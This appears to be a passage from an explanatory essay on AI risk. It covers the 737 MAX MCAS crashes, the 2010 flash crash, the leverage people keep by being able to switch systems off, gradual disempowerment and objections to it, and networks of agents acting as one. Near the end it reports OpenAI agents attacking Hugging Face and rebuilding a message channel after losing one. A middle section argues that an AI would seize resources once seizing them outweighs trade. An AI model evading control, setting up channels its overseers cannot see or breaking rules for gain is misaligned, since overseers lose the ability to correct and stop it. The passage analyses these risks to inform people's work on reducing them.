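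Machines wear out, and people clean the sensors, replace the bearings and cut back the trees beside power lines. The most capable models also need data centres that people supply with electricity and cooling. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people preserve their leverage over AI by controlling chips and data centres. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) suggested that machines might always have some deficiencies compared with living things, and that even superhuman successors should welcome ordinary humans as "the all-purpose backup".

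### What makes it more dangerous

Someone who reads a bad suggestion on a screen can ignore it, but nobody gets that chance if the software sends its output straight to a motor. Speed makes this worse. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to notice a fault and take over.

Shared software can also make many machines fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. This happened without any AI agent in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals on the same day.

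Shared flaws matter especially for backups. Suppose a safety system and its backup each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a flaw they share, both fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. If a company uses one AI model to control a plant and a copy of it to check the controls, the plant may be much less safe than the company thinks.

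When people depend on a system, switching it off causes harm. Let *S* be the harm from switching it off, *H* the harm if it is faulty and keeps running, and *p* the probability that it is faulty. Switching it off is worthwhile if *pH* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*H*. Suppose a fault in the software that balances a local power network would cause 1,000 units of harm. While engineers can still do the balancing by hand, an evening without the software causes 20 units, so they should switch it off if they think the chance of a fault is more than 2%. Ten years later those engineers have retired, and an evening without it causes 600 units. Their successors should leave it running unless they think that chance is more than 60%.

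The software hasn't changed in those ten years, but people now have less leverage over it, because the threat of switching it off deters an indifferent system only if people can bear the consequences of doing so.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two of the best-documented failures of automation involved neither hostility nor a general-purpose agent. One began with a design problem in Boeing's 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle like its predecessors. If the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

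In its October 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610, Indonesia's transport safety committee found that a workshop had miscalibrated one of the plane's two angle sensors, which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only that sensor, although the other one was working. Soon after the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain reversed the movement with a switch on his control column, but this also reset MCAS. Five seconds later, the sensor was still reading too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

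This happened more than 20 times before the plane dived into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have stopped the tail from moving the wrong way, but Boeing had disabled that cutoff for MCAS.

Pilots did have an off switch, which cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening, used the switch, and flown on by hand. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used it, on 10 March 2019, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

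The US House transportation committee's report of September 2020 attributed much of this to decisions at Boeing and its regulator. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because it kept applying the same fixed rule to the same false reading. It had no model of the pilots and couldn't search for a way around their switches, so the crashes aren't evidence that an AI would try to take control. They do show that a very simple component can kill hundreds of people if it has enough control over a physical system and people have too little time to overrule it. Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down further than pilots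 can correct by pulling on the column.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

MCAS was one bad component. The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 came instead from interactions between trading programs that mostly did what their owners had designed them to do. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the main official account that September.

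Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the main US share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size had taken the firm more than five hours.

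High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This reselling raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

A simplified model shows how strong this feedback can be. Let ordinary volume be *B* contracts a minute, and suppose the program sells *s*, each of which fast traders then resell *k* times. Total volume is *B* + *s*(1 + *k*), and since the program aims to make *s* equal to 9% of the total,

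*s* = 0.09*B* ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*))

With no reselling, the program sells about 0.1*B* a minute, and if traders resell each contract five times, it sells about 0.2*B*. With ten resales it would sell 9*B*, and with eleven there is no stable rate. The real program had a fixed total to sell and the real market was much less extreme, but the example still shows that a rule that looks safe on its own can become dangerous when other programs react to it.

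The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. As it fell, many firms' systems paused automatically, which left few buyers for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from the shares' recent values, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

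People still dispute the cause. The exchange's owner, CME Group, argued that the firm's order was too small a part of the market to explain the fall. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he never meant to fill, including on that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. In all of these accounts, no program was trying to crash the market, and none resisted the five-second pause. So, like the plane crashes, the episode is not evidence of AI takeover, but it does show that testing each program separately can miss a danger.

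### Which sectors experts think are most exposed

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries where AI could do most damage. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

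The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it.

Experts rated the information sector, national security and finance as the most exposed. They were especially worried about disinformation and loss of privacy in the information sector, weapons and cyberattacks in national security, and fraud and security flaws in finance. Health care received a median score of 4 for several risks, including overreliance on AI. Agriculture, manufacturing, hotels and restaurants mostly scored 2 or 3, partly because they used less AI.

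The experts were more worried about sectors where AI handles information, money or weapons than about factories and farms. One participant singled out sectors where AI is "deeply embedded" in important decisions and a failure would do widespread damage at once. By that standard, a bank's approval software may be more deeply embedded than a warehouse robot.

Experts in the study gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual, and 12% if they took pragmatic precautions. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The ranking of sectors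 is probably more reliable than the probabilities, although the last round ended before any of the incidents of 2026.

Concentration of power was one of five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions. In discussing why, Saeri and colleagues cite the argument that ordinary people have power partly because economies, states and cultures need their work and consent.

### Gradual disempowerment

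Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing it, in roughly these steps:

1. People influence the economy, the state and culture by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need their labour and thought.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
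3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, since those that refuse fall behind those that don't.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to what people want.
5. The effects reinforce one another, for instance when companies that employ hardly anyone use their wealth to influence the law.
6. Eventually people can't command enough resources to reverse the change, or perhaps even to feed themselves.

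*Position*, a conference version of the paper, says the loss would come mainly from machines that are more competitive than people in nearly every social function, including art and companionship, so it could happen even if no machine sought power.

The fourth step is central to the argument. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $60,000 a year and nobody can replace her. Her employer loses up to $60,000 if she leaves, so she can bargain for a good share of that. If software can do the job for $2,000 a year, her departure costs the employer only $2,000, and she can't win more than that by threatening to leave. She loses this bargaining power even though she is as skilled as before and her employer may like her very much.

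Governments depend on people in a similar way. A state funded by income tax needs its citizens to work, whereas one with enough oil can do without most of their taxes, and many oil states have been less responsive to their people. A ruler also needs soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. If AI produced the revenue and did the soldiers' work, the ruler would have less to fear from a general strike or a mutiny. Citizens would still have the vote, but nobody knows how long it would protect them without these other sources of leverage.

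### Objections to the argument

The most common objection is that somebody would own all this AI. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, several people doubted that humanity as a whole could lose control if each AI system reliably did what its owner wanted. Shareholders would still receive the profits and could still change how a company behaved. One critic expected a few people to end up with most of the power, and asked for a concrete story in which nobody had it. A defender of the paper replied that he knew very little about what the companies he owned shares in were doing. The critic answered that companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway.

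I think the critics have the stronger argument about whether *all* humans would lose power. But most people don't own much of any company, and for them, rule by a few hundred owners of AI might be hard to distinguish from disempowerment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that if AI remains a tool, the alignment problem moves from the machines to the people who control them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion informally guessed that an outcome like gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power was about 40% likely, but this figure combines the two outcomes that critics distinguish.

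Critics also expect people to ask their AI advisers what is going wrong and how to stop it, which would help a great deal if people listened. Another participant doubted that they would, and proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI that only satisfies the wishes of unwise people won't make them wiser. For example, an assistant won't question a user's beliefs if the user has told it not to.

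*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* compares a common set of reassurances about AI to a shell game. People often say that the state can tax AI companies, that voters can discipline the state, or that a healthy culture will keep voters alert. The paper argues that each reply passes the problem to a different system, while all of these systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time. This is a fair answer to anyone who looks at one system in isolation, but it doesn't prove that all of them would fail together. A country might tax AI heavily while its citizens still had plenty of leverage.

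Law could also protect people, as it already protects many who have little bargaining power. Some writers propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they benefit from peaceful trade with people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* objects that such rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. If trade brings in 10 units a year and the AI discounts the future at 5%, all future trade is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 units to it. The AI would gain more by seizing 300 units if it could do so without punishment. The paper accepts that people would be safe if laws still bound AI after people had lost their leverage, but it is hard to see who would enforce those laws.

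The sharpest criticism from social science is by Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that every feedback in these scenarios makes the problem worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, countries to take different paths, and some trends to reverse. He adds that these reactions may begin well before AI can replace most workers, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened.

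History mostly supports Jedlička's criticism, since people rarely give up their livelihoods quietly. But resistance doesn't guarantee a good outcome. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from the social conflict, and resistance is most effective while people still have labour to withdraw. His criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show how a rough one would end.

Handing work to machines doesn't by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. On their definition, people are permanently disempowered only when no realistic way back remains. A city that lets AI run its buses but keeps its drivers' training school can return to human drivers, though it may lose that option if it closes the school to save money.

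### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed brings it down. According to Jedlička, the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

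Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with society collapsing, whereas gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could end with institutions that work very efficiently but no longer serve people.

Suppose a country's emergency services have 20 units of spare capacity, and a bad storm uses 12. Every month, fraud, software failures and cyberattacks use up 3 units, and staff restore 2. The services can cope with the storm in any of the first eight months. In the ninth, they have only 11 units left, and the same storm would overwhelm them. An inquiry would probably blame the storm, since none of the monthly losses was large enough to attract much attention.

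If staff restored 3 units a month instead of 2, the reserve would never shrink. Harms therefore accumulate only if damage outpaces repair. This example illustrates Jedlička's complaint that these scenarios leave out opposing forces. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) stresses that no single agent or defining event causes this sort of loss of control. Much of the work of reducing the danger therefore has to go into how society integrates AI and looks after people's needs, because making an individual model safer would not be enough.

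### Whether a network can be an agent

The dangerous network described so far is a collection of separate parts. The danger would be different if the network as a whole were an agent, with its combined behaviour directed at some goal.

Connected devices act like a single agent only if they share a target, or receive messages that lead them to act as if they did. If a house has a heater set to keep it above 20 degrees and a cooler set to keep it below 18, the two will run against each other all day and waste electricity. If the owner connects both to a program with one target temperature, the house as a whole starts to behave like a simple agent.

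In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including the possibility that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". He added that if networking had spread into embedded systems everywhere by the time superintelligence arrived, it might seem as if our artefacts as a whole had suddenly awakened. By 2010 he had a separate name, Digital Gaia, for a world full of tiny networked sensors, processors and devices that act on their surroundings, and he called it a clear and credible path to superhuman intelligence.

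Vinge's 2010 notes don't explain how all these devices would come to share a goal. Billions of sensors could give an intelligent system excellent information and wide physical reach without being a mind themselves. His idea is therefore better evidence that embedded AI and superintelligence are compatible than that one will grow into the other.

In a 2012 paper, Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher at the Free University of Brussels, argued that a "brain in a vat" couldn't become superintelligent by thinking alone, because intelligence develops through rich interaction with the outside world. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

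Language models have since made his argument look too strict, because they gained broad abilities mainly from text. People with bodies wrote most of that text, though, so the models did have indirect contact with the world. But his argument also gives anyone who finds embedding reassuring a reason to worry. If he is right that great intelligence has to be embedded in the world, we should expect it to develop in phones, vehicles and power grids.

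*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a more concrete mechanism, arguing that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills. One agent might find financial data, another analyse it and a third write software, and by passing work between them the group could do jobs that no member could do alone. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, but Drexler emphasised that people could keep the services separate, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that find and hire each other without anyone having planned the combination.

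Like a city, a patchwork of this kind might be very capable without having a goal of its own. It becomes more like an agent when its members share an objective and divide the work. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to this, although most of them were copies of one model with similar tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues want developers to supervise the exchanges between agents as well as the agents themselves. They propose closed or partly closed markets in which agents trade services under rules, with auditable records, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight. The five-second pause in 2010 was a simple control of this kind. It worked because every order for those contracts went through one exchange. OpenAI's agents built a new message system within days of losing the first one, so a similar pause would be much harder to impose on agents that can set up their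 own channels.
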